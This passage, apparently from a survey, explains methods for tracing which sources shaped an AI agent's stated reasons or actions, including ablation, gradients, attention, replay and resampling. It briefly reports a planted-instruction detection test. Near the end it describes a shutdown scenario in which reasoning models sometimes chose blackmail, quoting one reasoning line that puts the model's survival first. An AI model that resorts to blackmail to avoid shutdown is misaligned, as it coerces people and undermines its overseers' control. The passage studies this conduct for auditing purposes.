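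- The *attribution preservation score* (APS) combines these two as 2 × BCS × CAC / (BCS + CAC).
- *Source separation precision* (SSP) is the share of passages that a method assigns to the right origin, either the fine-tuning or the context alone.

TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of nine combinations of model and *k*. The rankings changed a great deal after fine-tuning, with CAC between 0.34 and 0.56. In the worst cases, the old ranking was almost no use for predicting the new one, since two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33.

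Trinh and colleagues consider this a fault, because a passage that supports an answer supports it whatever the model already knows. But for tracing influence, some change is correct, since a passage that gave the original model new information may make no difference to a model that has since learned it. After fine-tuning, scores generally fell for the three methods based on the response's log-probability, but barely moved for TokenShapley's method, which compares the model's internal representations instead. SelfCite also rewards a citation when removing the cited text lowers the response's log-probability, so it would give little reward for citing a document that the model didn't need.

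None of the four methods identified where a passage came from much better than guessing. The best SSP was 0.52, and guessing would give 0.5. The methods produce scores rather than labels, so Trinh and colleagues added a rule to each for turning scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, the rule labeled a passage as used from the context if it had at least an equal share of the total score, and otherwise as known from training. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the label also depended on how well the model could answer without any passages. A different cutoff wouldn't have helped, because a random held-back passage outscored a random fine-tuning passage only about half the time.

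The rules partly explain this failure, because they label a low-scoring passage "known from training", and an irrelevant passage from the held-back collection also scores low. The correct labels also record only which collection a passage came from. A fine-tuned model could still have read the answer from a passage it had seen before, and it may have seen some of the held-back material in its original training. The experiment therefore shows that a passage's score can't show where it came from, but not that the methods mismeasure the effect of deleting it.

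A few more passes through the model can narrow down what a low leave-one-out score means:

| Source as the only one in the context | Removing all sources | Likely explanation of the low score |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain | Large drop | Another source has the same content. |
| No gain | Large drop | The source is irrelevant, or matters only in combination with others. |
| No gain | Little or no drop | The model could have written the reason without any of the sources. |

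R fits the first row, with a gain of 4 alone and a drop of 5 when both sources go.

A reason such as "A has a history of outages" could fit the last row if A's earlier problems were widely reported. The auditor would then know that the analyst didn't need R, but not whether it used R anyway. Replacing R with a table that shows no outages would show whether the analyst uses such a table when it contradicts what the model learned. It wouldn't show whether the analyst used R when R agreed with that knowledge, which is one reason researchers have trained probes to look for the difference in a model's activations.

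## Scoring sources with gradients and attention

Leave-one-out needs a separate pass through the model for every source. Gradients and attention weights, two kinds of numbers from inside the model, can score all the sources at once. But neither measures what would happen if a source were removed.

### Gradient scores

Before a model does anything else with a token, it looks up the token's embedding. The gradient of an output with respect to that embedding describes how fast the output would change if the numbers in the embedding changed slightly. *Gradient saliency* turns this into a score for each source:

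1. Choose a number J that represents the decision, such as the log-probability of "its outages doubled last quarter".
2. Run the model on the recorded context to compute J.
3. Run a backward pass, which works back through the model's layers and gives the gradient of J for every input token.
4. Reduce each token's gradient to a single number, usually by adding up the absolute values of its entries.
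5. Add up these numbers over the tokens of each source.

If eᵢ is the embedding of token *i*, then

score(s) = Σ ‖∂J/∂eᵢ‖₁, summed over the tokens i in s

This takes one forward and one backward pass, however many sources there are.

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a source, so it can miss the effect of deleting the source entirely. Suppose P's message could be faded in from *t* = 0 (absent) to *t* = 1 (fully present), and the log-probability of the analyst's sentence rose by 5 × (1 − (1 − t)²). Deleting the message would lower the log-probability by 5. But the slope is 10 × (1 − t), which is zero at *t* = 1, so the message's gradient score would be zero. Adding up the absolute values of the gradient entries also discards their signs, so a message that defends Supplier A could score highly for a sentence that rejects it. A variant called gradient × input keeps the sign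 by multiplying each gradient entry by the matching embedding entry before adding.

The choice of J matters as well. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, looked at why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking". Yin and Neubig instead differentiated the gap between two candidates:

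J = logit("barking") − logit("crying")

"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" (Yin and Neubig, 2022) scores each input word by how much it leads a model to predict one token rather than another. Its gradient-based scores use the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities. For example, when a model completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", the credit goes to "dog" if the alternative is "crying" and to "stop" if the alternative is "walking". The paper also tests the method on sentence pairs where a grammatical rule determines which earlier word should matter. The contrastive scores generally picked out that word better than ordinary scores, which consider only the predicted token and did not always beat random scores.

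### Attention scores

Each layer of a model contains many attention heads. When the model computes the next token, each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read, and mixes information from them in those proportions. An attention score adds up the weight that falls on a source:

Attn(s) = average, over the tokens of the reason, of the total weight on the tokens of s

The simplest version then averages this over all heads and layers. The model already computes the attention weights as it writes, so software that saves them during writing doesn't need to run the model again.

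An attention weight shows how much a head reads from a token, but later layers may not use that information. A token may also carry information from earlier tokens, so attention to the analyst's own notes could be passing on the figures in R. If P's message were removed, the weight it had received would shift to other tokens, perhaps those of R, and the model might still write the same sentence. Attention knockout, which blocks attention to a source and measures the change, does test an effect, but it is a form of ablation.

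How well attention scores predict the effects of ablation depends heavily on the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention came close to their own method, ContextCite, on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split among models that also read images, audio and video. They scored 15 document excerpts by adding up the attention in the last third of the layers, then hid the two highest-scoring excerpts and measured how much further the response's log-probability fell than when they hid two random ones. This extra drop was 95% as large as the one from hiding the excerpts chosen by leave-one-out for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but only about a quarter as large for MiniCPM-o 4.5.

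Summed attention also favors long sources, because it adds up weight over more tokens. In the first of these models, the scores correlated with excerpt length at 0.51, while leave-one-out effects correlated with it at only 0.09. Dividing the scores by length overcorrected, changing their correlation with length to −0.60.

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) average only the highest-weighted tokens in each text, because only a few tokens may carry informative weights. They also found that when several texts could each lead to the same output, attention spreads across them, as it might between P's message and R. To reduce this effect, they score many random subsets of the texts, in which rival texts are less likely to appear together, and average the results. This brings back some extra passes, but AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM.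 In a test with instructions planted in sets of Wikipedia passages, 95% of the texts AttnTrace picked were planted ones, compared with 80% for TracLLM.

Neither gradients nor attention is clearly better. In *ICE* (2026), attention did better on short film-review sentences, while the two were about level on long reviews. The results also depended on how the testers removed text. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate for one Llama model was 86.4% when they deleted words and 42.6% when they filled the gaps with other text.

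### Learning which heads to trust

Some heads are far more informative than others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a football kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 concentrated on the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the match report, while a head in layer 6 concentrated on apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads mixes the two. Their method, AT2, gives each head *h* in layer *l* its own coefficient θ:

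score(s) = Σ θₗₕ × Attnₗₕ(s), summed over all layers and heads

AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers made 32 random deletions, each removing half of the tokens on average, and recorded the probability of the original response after each one. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as strongly as possible with the logits of those probabilities. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once for each model. Scoring a new case then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. A gradient score is much slower, because the backward pass alone takes about eight times as long as AT2.

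On new examples, AT2 predicted the effects of deletions about as well as a ContextCite-style model fitted to each example with many ablations, and consistently better than average attention or gradients. This held for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task being tested. Wang and colleagues got weaker results when they used AT2 to find planted text, and suggest that the useful heads may differ between tasks. But Yan and colleagues' results support learning head weights. Before they trained the weights for MiniCPM-o 4.5, hiding the top excerpts caused a drop about a quarter as large as leave-one-out's. After training, it was 96% as large, and four fifths of the learned weight lay outside the late layers they had been using. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, training also removed nearly all of the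 bias towards long excerpts.

AT2 can also score a model's own earlier reasoning, which would help an auditor check whether the analyst's sentence depended on one of its earlier remarks. But AT2 only estimates what ablation would find, and because it adds up scores as ContextCite does, it has the same problem with the overlap between R and P's message.

### Asking about one part of an action

These scores each cover a whole sentence or action, but parts of an action can have different origins. Suppose the analyst records its decision with a tool call that takes a supplier's name and a reason. It may have chosen that tool because its instructions were to log every rejection, and copied the reason from P. A single ranking of sources for the call would mix the origins of the tool choice and the reason. Qian and colleagues produce one ranking for each action, and the benchmark in *Long-Horizon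 Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) gives each action one primary cause.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, make the auditor's question part of the input. One of their examples is an airline agent that cancels a reservation. Asked which policy governed the cancellation, their system should find a rule in the agent's instructions. Asked where the reservation number came from, it should find the customer's message. The customer-service agent may run on a closed model, so the system uses small open models as substitutes. Each substitute reads the log of the run and ranks its steps as follows:

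1. A template turns the question into an alternative action that lacks the part in question. If the auditor asks about the reason in the analyst's tool call, the alternative is to act without committing to that reason.
2. The substitute reads the log and a multiple-choice question about what the agent should do next, with the real action and the alternative as options A and B. The software subtracts the alternative's logit from the real action's.
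3. It repeats this with the options swapped, in case the substitute favors one letter, and takes the average as J.
4. A backward pass gives each token a saliency aᵢ, the sum of the absolute values of its gradient.
5. The software weights each token by its relevance to the question, wᵢ = aᵢ × exp(Rᵢ / τ), where Rᵢ is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the question's main words.
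6. It adds up the weights in each step of the log and divides by the square root of the number of tokens.

The parameter τ controls how much relevance counts. At τ = 0.1, the value used for two of the three substitutes, a token whose cosine is 0.3 higher gets about 20 times the weight for the same gradient. At τ = 1, used for the third, it gets only 1.35 times. The square root in the final calculation is a compromise between a sum, which favors long steps, and an average, which can obscure the effect of a few decisive words.

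The question affects the ranking. Liu and colleagues took 40 runs in which two parameters of the same action had different origins and scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct step. The score was 0.515 with the right question, 0.228 with a vague question about the action's parameters, and 0.180 with a question about the other parameter. The rankings from the question about the other parameter scored 0.506 when judged against that parameter's origin.

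### Results on A3Bench

To test the method, Liu and colleagues built A3Bench, a set of 1,396 questions about actions in runs from customer-service simulations and a security benchmark. Each question has one correct source, which is the point in the log where the relevant information or instruction first took effect. It also has a list of the later steps that carried that information or instruction to the action. GPT-5.6 proposed these labels, and people reviewed them. The main test used 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1.

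Source Hit@1 is the share of questions for which the top-ranked step is the correct source. It varied a great deal between substitutes:

| Substitute model | Gradient method | Leave-one-out | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.8% | 45.2% | 42.4% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 57.3% | 32.5% | 37.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.5% | 34.3% | 36.9% |

The gradient method needed two forward passes and one backward pass per question, compared with an average of about 41 forward passes for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite. It took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds, while the other two took 9.6 to 16. With Qwen3.5-2B, leave-one-out performed best, but the gradient method put the correct source in its top three more often, for 70.9% of questions compared with 62.4%.

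The comparison favored the gradient method, because leave-one-out and ContextCite scored the whole action without using the question. But the question does not explain all of the gradient method's lead. With Granite, a plain gradient of the action's log-probability, corrected only for length, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.551, compared with 0.448 for leave-one-out. With Qwen, the plain gradient scored 0.370 and leave-one-out scored 0.564. A fairer test would delete each step and measure the change in the same J, which would show whether the gradient approximates ablation well when both use the same question.

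The full system combines the three substitutes. If all of them rank the same step first, that step is the answer. Otherwise a fourth small model, Qwen3.5-4B, chooses among their top three. This found the correct source for 64.5% of questions in 7.4 seconds each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models that Liu and colleagues asked directly, managed 60.4% in 14.1 seconds. It is no longer among the strongest models, so this comparison may not hold for newer ones. The averages also hide large differences between the four kinds of question:

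| Kind of question | What it asks | Full system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | Which rule governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Failure propagation | Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behavior | What led the agent to do something unsafe? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Parameter provenance | Where did a value in the tool call come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |

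The questions in the last row are the closest to tracing a stated reason, and the system answered them correctly about half as often as Claude did. In 73.3% of its errors on these questions, it chose a later mention of the information. In one run, a customer asked an agent to look up an address in their order history. A tool result introduced the ZIP code 77242, which the agent used to update an order and then the customer's account. Asked where the ZIP code in the account update came from, the system pointed to the order update. Neither the gradient nor the relevance score accounts for which mention came first. For an exact string like a ZIP code, searching the log for its first appearance would have found the answer. A reworded claim such as "outages doubled" is harder to search for, and the system could easily credit the analyst's own note instead of P's message.

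### What a correct answer means

The A3Bench labels describe the visible log. GPT-5.6 and the human reviewers read the run to decide where the relevant information first appeared, and nobody removed that step to see whether GPT-4.1 would have acted differently. Liu and colleagues say that their traces don't establish causes inside the acting model. In the supplier case, a reader of the log might label R as the source of the outage claim because the figures first appeared there, even if the analyst had only copied "doubled" from P. At least one reviewer doubted the labeled source for 17.6% of the questions, in each case because another source was also plausible. Without those questions, the full system scored 70.4% and Claude 67.9%.

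Another result suggests that the labels don't reflect the acting model's computation. For the questions about runs by Qwen3.5-9B, Liu and colleagues could compute the gradients with the acting model itself. Granite models with two and eight billion parameters ranked the labeled sources better, even though they were much less likely to choose the same actions. If the labels recorded what had influenced Qwen3.5-9B, its own gradients would probably have some advantage, but gradients are too rough a measure for this to be conclusive.

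Yan and colleagues found the same gap between what people mark as evidence and what a model depends on. In their document test, attention ranked an excerpt that people had marked as evidence above an unmarked one 83% of the time, compared with 72% for leave-one-out. Yet hiding the excerpts that leave-one-out ranked highest lowered the response's probability slightly more than hiding those that attention ranked highest. So leave-one-out's low scores on A3Bench don't show that it is worse at measuring influence.

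### When a substitute stands in for the acting model

A substitute model can find relevant text in a log without resembling the acting model. But if an auditor wants to know what influenced the acting model, the two models need to depend on the same sources. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this on 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They gave each model 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage, removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, and measured the change in the log-odds of "yes". They then compared pairs of models using r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that the other's account for. The median r² was 0.72 for the answers, 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of removing single words.

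Some of the gap between 0.72 and 0.45 comes from pooling the questions. Two models that both answer correctly will answer "yes" to the same questions, which raises the first figure even if their answers have little else in common. Among questions with the same correct answer that both models got right, the figure for the answers was about 0.2, below the 0.5 to 0.6 for the effects. But measurement noise alone doesn't explain the models' disagreement about which sentences matter, since r² between repeated measurements was at least 0.91.

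Models from the same family don't always match closely. In the AttriBoT experiments, the r² between a small and a large Llama model was 0.88, but Chlenski and colleagues found an r² of only 0.56 between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

Attention can make two models look more alike than they are. The median r² between models' average attention patterns was 0.90, but attention in one model accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in the effects of removing sentences in another. This comparison puts attention at a disadvantage, because attention weights are never negative, while removing a sentence can push the answer towards either "yes" or "no". Still, similar attention patterns are no evidence that two models depend on the same sentences.

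A substitute is most reliable when one piece of evidence stands out. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of the passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. Qwen found strong support in a single sentence in a third of cases, and in those it was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a count of shared words and 29% for chance. In the other cases, it was right 47% of the time. The supplier case is probably one of the harder ones, because R and P's message both support "doubled".

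Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because neither gives users log-probabilities. An auditor can't check a substitute for such models this way, but can still use one to decide what to test. In the AttriBoT experiments, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel kept the half of the sources that a small model scored highest, and that half included about 90% of the sources that mattered most to the large model. An auditor with a similar shortlist could rerun the closed agent without R, without P's message and without both, several times each, and compare the reasons it gives.

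## Following a reason back through a long run

In a long run, much of what an agent reads is its own writing. Suppose the analyst reads R and P's message, writes a note that says "A unreliable, outages doubled (see R)", and then spends twenty steps on prices and delivery times. When it rejects A "because its outages doubled last quarter", the note is probably the text that most directly shaped this sentence. A method that looks back only one step will attribute the sentence to the note, which only repeats the claim, and miss R and P's message, where the claim came from.

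In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on tasks that required finding several facts scattered through a long text. They used an existing attribution method to score how much each earlier token contributed to the answer. As the model's written reasoning grew longer, the reasoning's share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90%. The method also got worse at ranking the input tokens. When the model answered directly, 26% of the tokens containing the needed facts ranked in the top tenth of input tokens, compared with fewer than 10% when it reasoned first.

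### Direct and total effects

The *direct effect* of a source is the change that results when an auditor removes it from what the agent reads at one step and keeps everything else the same. The *total effect* is the change that results when the source is absent from the whole run, so every later step can differ.

In the earlier ablation example, R's leave-one-out score of 0.5 is its direct effect, because the auditor deletes R but keeps P's message. R's total effect is 5, the loss that would follow if P had never read R either. The auditor measures this by deleting R before either agent has read it and running both agents again. The difference of 4.5 is what R contributed through P.

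If *r* is the analyst's sentence, *m* the message P sent, and *m′* the message P would have sent without R, then

direct effect = log p(r | R, m) − log p(r | no R, m)

total effect = log p(r | R, m) − log p(r | no R, m′)

The total effect depends on *m′*, which the auditor can learn only by running P again. If P had a second report with the same figures, *m′* would still contain "doubled" and R's total effect would be close to 0.5. P also samples its messages randomly, so they vary between runs and the auditor needs many reruns. It is then easier to compare how often the analyst gives outages as its reason with and without R.

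An engineer who has found a typo in R needs the total effect, because P's message repeats the wrong number. The direct effect shows how much R still mattered to an analyst that had already heard from P. The distinction also applies within a single agent. If the auditor deletes R but keeps the analyst's note, the auditor again measures only a direct effect.

Editing the log can also create situations that could never have happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that an error may have changed the world as well as the text. Suppose P's message had led another agent to cancel an order with A. If the auditor deletes the message but keeps the cancellation, the analyst sees a canceled order with no explanation. To measure the total effect, the auditor has to restart the run from before the message.

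### Rerunning from an earlier point

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for such experiments. The software keeps the recorded run up to a chosen step, changes that step, and lets the agent continue from there many times. The change can be a different action, tool result, history or model. It can also be a new random sample of the same decision, which shows how much the outcome depended on chance at that step.

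A fresh draw at one step also redraws every later step, which makes early steps look more important than they were. Suppose the analyst's choice of which supplier to look up first didn't matter, but the later decision to trust P did. Redrawing the first choice also redraws the second, so both seem to affect the outcome. Shah addresses this by selecting the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. After this "point of commitment", fresh draws no longer rescue the run.

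A weakness of this rule is that the step it selects can depend on the number of reruns. With more reruns, the software can detect smaller effects, so a later step may qualify. Fresh draws are also poorly suited to finding sources. If the analyst rejects A every time it reads R and P's message, redrawing its decisions changes nothing, because the cause lies in what it read. The auditor would have to swap R for a different report, using the operation that replaces a tool result.

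Shah also calculates Shapley values for steps that cause a failure only in combination. In an artificial system where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, those steps received 0.44 and 0.45. The values for all the steps added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. Shah tested the estimates against known causes only in artificial systems like this one. The software doesn't cover real tools with side effects, and an auditor can't send A a second termination notice as a test.

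*Causal Agent Replay* redraws the agent's own decisions, whereas *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose corrected versions of a step and then reruns everything after it. The step counts as responsible if any correction turns the failure into a success. This is useful for repair, but a late step can count as responsible even if the error began much earlier. If R contains a typo, correcting the analyst's note might fix the decision while leaving the typo in R.

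A rerun is informative only if it starts from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of an agent's environment. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add randomness, and the tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot behaved identically to each other in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Saving that position too removed all the differences.

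An auditor who only compared restored copies with each other would have missed this problem. The problem didn't change the final grade in any of the 24 states, but the experiment used no language model, so it can't show how much such mismatches distort results about real agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend first replaying the run without edits and reporting how well the replay matches the original. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's.

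Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a company's servers, because their output can vary even at the settings meant to prevent it. The auditor can still compare two sets of reruns, one unedited and one without R. If the analyst cites outages in 45 of 50 unedited reruns and in 5 of 50 without R, R's total effect is about 80 percentage points. If the analyst cites outages in only 10 of the 50 unedited reruns, either the original run was unusual or the replay is missing something.

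### Revealing the run one item at a time

Reruns require a working copy of every agent and tool involved. The method that Qian and colleagues describe in *The Why Behind the Action* needs only the log and the acting model. It splits the log into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one observation or one output of the agent. It then shows them to the model in order and records how the log-probability of the final action *a* changes:

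gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

A component with a large gain made the action much more likely when that component first appeared. Within the components with the largest gains, the method scores each sentence by adding its drop and its hold, the same two quantities that SelfCite adds to reward a citation. The drop measures how necessary the sentence was for the action, given the components up to Cᵢ, and the hold measures how close the sentence came to being sufficient by itself.

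Each component gets credit only for what it adds to the earlier ones, so a relay that merely repeats something should score low if the agent reads it after the original. The credit shared by R and P's message goes to whichever the analyst read first, even though P took the figure from R in both cases.

In one test, an agent instructed to be extremely frugal gives a family financial advice. The user ignores its advice to look for something cheaper and buys an expensive gaming laptop, then reports a month later that the purchase has saved and earned money. When the user asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommends it. The report about the laptop had the largest gain, and its highest-scoring sentence was about earning $800 from freelance video editing. This is a plausible explanation for the recommendation, although the report doesn't mention chairs.

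In another case, the method picked a relay instead of the original source. A user tells a delivery agent about a heavy rainstorm, and the agent updates its memory to say the risk is high, then moves a package from the front door to the garage. The largest gain came from the memory update, not the user's message. The update probably scored higher because it turned the news into the conditions mentioned in the agent's instructions. A relay that draws a conclusion can make an action much more likely than the original information did.

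Qian and colleagues tested the sentence scores on nine runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, eight of which they had designed. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The top-ranked sentence was correct at a rate of 0.944, compared with 0.833 for both leave-one-out and ContextCite, a gap equivalent to one run out of nine. The test also scored only the choice of sentences within components that the method had already selected, so it provides little evidence about whether the method finds the right part of a long log.

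Like those in A3Bench, these labels can show whether a method picks the sentences a careful reader would pick, but not whether those sentences influenced the model. Requiring all five people to agree also favors obvious cases. A better test of the laptop explanation would be to rerun the agent without the laptop report and see how often it still recommends the chair.

### What happens at longer range

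*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, a benchmark that Huawei researchers published in August 2026, tests the choice of component on a much larger scale. It contains 1,351 runs in which agents carried out a task, did something unsafe or refused to. Each run has a label for the primary component, the root cause of the behavior. Some unsafe runs also have labels for a chain of other steps that contributed to the behavior. A language model helped label the runs and people reviewed the labels, but according to the paper, some runs have more than one plausible explanation.

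The researchers tried two baselines, the incremental gain that Qian and colleagues use and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out ranked the primary component first in 53.7% of runs, and incremental gain did so in 36.9%. Combining the results for all three types of behavior shows that this lead comes entirely from the easy cases:

| Position of the primary component | Runs | Leave-one-out | Incremental gain |
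|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately before the behavior | 511 | 92% | 45% |
| Further back | 838 | 30% | 32% |

Leave-one-out did worst on ordinary tasks with a distant cause, where it was right 12% of the time, compared with 47% for incremental gain. The cause in such runs is typically the user's request. By the time the agent acts, its own steps have probably restated the request, so deleting the original changes little. For refusals with a distant cause, though, leave-one-out did better than incremental gain. It was right 45% of the time, compared with 13%.

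The chains show a similar bias towards later steps. Leave-one-out ranked 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out an unsafe action among its top three, depending on where the runs came from, but only 21% to 29% of the steps through which an attacker's influence had spread. The runs are not especially long. The average distance from the primary component to the behavior was 2.4 to 3.9 components, and the maximum was 23. An agent that works for days would presumably be harder to trace.

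### Working backwards through the relays

A one-step method can go further back if the auditor applies it repeatedly. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, do this for conversations between users and agents that call tools:

1. Score every earlier turn for its contribution to the claim, and keep the three highest.
2. If one of these is the agent's own turn, score the turns before it in the same way.
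3. If it is a tool result, go to the turn in which the agent called the tool, and continue from there.
4. Stop at a message from the user or a system instruction, or after eight levels.
5. At each turn, discard links that score less than 85% of the strongest one.

In one example, an airline agent tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". One-step attribution gives the highest score to a tool result that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Repeating the attribution leads back to an earlier turn in which the agent worked out that the customer was eligible, and from there to the customer's health reason and the booking record that lists the insurance.

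In airline and retail conversations by GPT-4.1, average attention from a small Llama model found 19% of the original sources in one step and 89% when applied repeatedly. The F1 score, which also penalizes wrongly selected turns, rose from 24 to 68, so the method wasn't finding more sources just by returning most of the conversation. Language models wrote the correct answers, and people checked samples and settled some disagreements. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the results measure agreement with these answers, not with what happened inside the agent.

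The 89% figure also covers only the endpoints, which are messages from users and system instructions. R would reach the analyst as a tool result, so the trace would pass through R and continue to whatever prompted the analyst to search for it. To find out where the outage figures came from, an auditor has to look at the middle of the path. P's work is in a different log, which the auditor would have to trace separately.

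A path of strong links can also mislead. The analyst's note says "outages doubled (see R)". Deleting R might make the note much less likely because the analyst could no longer refer to it, and deleting the note might make the final sentence much less likely. But the analyst could have copied "doubled" from P. The first link would then depend on the words "see R" and the second on the word "doubled". Tokengeist can't separate the effects of these words because, after the first step, it explains whole turns.

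*FlashTrace*, the method that Pan and colleagues developed, reduces this problem by giving more weight to the parts of the reasoning that mattered. Its first pass scores all earlier tokens for their contribution to the answer. The second pass explains the reasoning, with each reasoning token weighted by its first score, so "doubled" can count for more than "see R". If w⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the scores of the input in pass *k*, and ρₖ is the share of the score that went to the reasoning, the final scores are

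w = w⁽⁰⁾ + ρ₀ w⁽¹⁾ + ρ₀ρ₁ w⁽²⁾ + …

Suppose the first pass attributes 90% to the analyst's reasoning, 6% to P's message and 4% to R. The second pass attributes that reasoning 50% to P's message, 10% to R and 40% to other reasoning. P's message ends up with 6 + 0.9 × 50 = 51%, and R with 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13%. The remaining 36% belongs to the other reasoning, and a third pass would divide it further. Pan and colleagues used only two passes, which they found was enough in their tests.

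FlashTrace scores a whole passage at once instead of repeating the calculation for every token. For 5,000 tokens of output, it took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest other method took more than 38 minutes. On puzzles that required the model to follow a series of variable assignments, it ranked 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, while no other method exceeded 26%. The advantage was much smaller on questions that combine facts from several documents (38% compared with 34%), and it disappeared on some simple retrieval tasks.

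The scores estimate how much information flows from one token to another, and Pan and colleagues say these estimates aren't direct causal effects. When the researchers removed high-scoring tokens, the probability of the output generally fell faster than with the other methods, which is some evidence that the scores track influence. But the scores can't be negative, so a message that argued against the final decision could look like one that argued for it. *DeltaTrace* (2026) proposes signed scores for reasoning models.

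### A map of one chain of thought

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate the influence of every step of a run on every later one. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the input into units x₁, x₂ and so on, and the reasoning and answer into units y₁, y₂ and so on. It deletes one unit at a time and runs the remaining text through the model, which gives the new log-probabilities of all the later units at once. It then fits a linear model for each output unit *t*:

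average log-probability of yₜ = γₜ + Σ αₛₜ × (1 if xₛ is present) + Σ βᵤₜ × (1 if yᵤ is present)

The second sum covers only the output units before yₜ. Each α estimates the influence of an input unit, each β estimates the influence of an earlier step, and γₜ is the value when all of them are missing. For the analyst's run, one table would show the links from R and P's message to the note, from the note to the final sentence, and from both sources directly to the final sentence. Making the table takes about as many passes through the model as there are units.

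Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five sets of questions. They deleted the units that each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the later text fell. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the best version of its closest competitor. When the same reasoning model ranked its own steps, the scores were about half as high or lower, which is another reason not to rely on what an agent says about its sources.

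This test favors AttriCoT because it measures nearly the same thing that AttriCoT uses to compute its scores. The closest competitor instead measures changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. With one deletion per unit and no penalty on the weights, AttriCoT's scores are leave-one-out scores. Each score measures a unit's direct effect with the rest of the text held fixed, so R and P's message would hide each other's influence on the note. A version with twice as many deletions, including pairs of units, did only slightly better in the tests.

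The tables also show that the input mattered most, relative to earlier reasoning, at the start, then less, then more again about halfway through or later. Wei and colleagues think the models may be checking a tentative answer against the question, though they haven't tested this. If agents do the same, the analyst might write its note from P's message and consult R only later, when it checks the claim.

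### Letting the model write the alternative

All of these scores keep the later text as it was. If the auditor instead deletes the sentence "A's outages worry me" from the analyst's reasoning and lets the analyst continue from there, it may write the same thought again two sentences later. The deletion would then seem to have no effect, even if the thought was essential.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compare the outcomes with those that follow when the sentence stays. If the idea comes back, they cut again at that point and resample. The number of cuts it takes to keep the idea out is the sentence's *resilience*. Its importance is

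importance = D_KL[outcomes when the idea never returns ‖ outcomes when the sentence is present]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical.

The researchers applied this method to a well-known test in which an agent learns that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their reasoning included remarks such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These remarks stopped reappearing after one to four cuts, and removing them hardly changed the outcomes, with an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences had more effect. A concern for survival might still have influenced the models without appearing in the text, but writing it down made little difference. The analyst's remark about outages could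 matter just as little if the analyst would have rejected A over its prices anyway.

Researchers often test reasoning by inserting sentences they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues compared these with resampled sentences, which the model produced when it continued from the same point. Both kinds expressed things like doubt or ethical concerns, which might discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other models or other runs had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail, but some resampled sentences eliminated it entirely.

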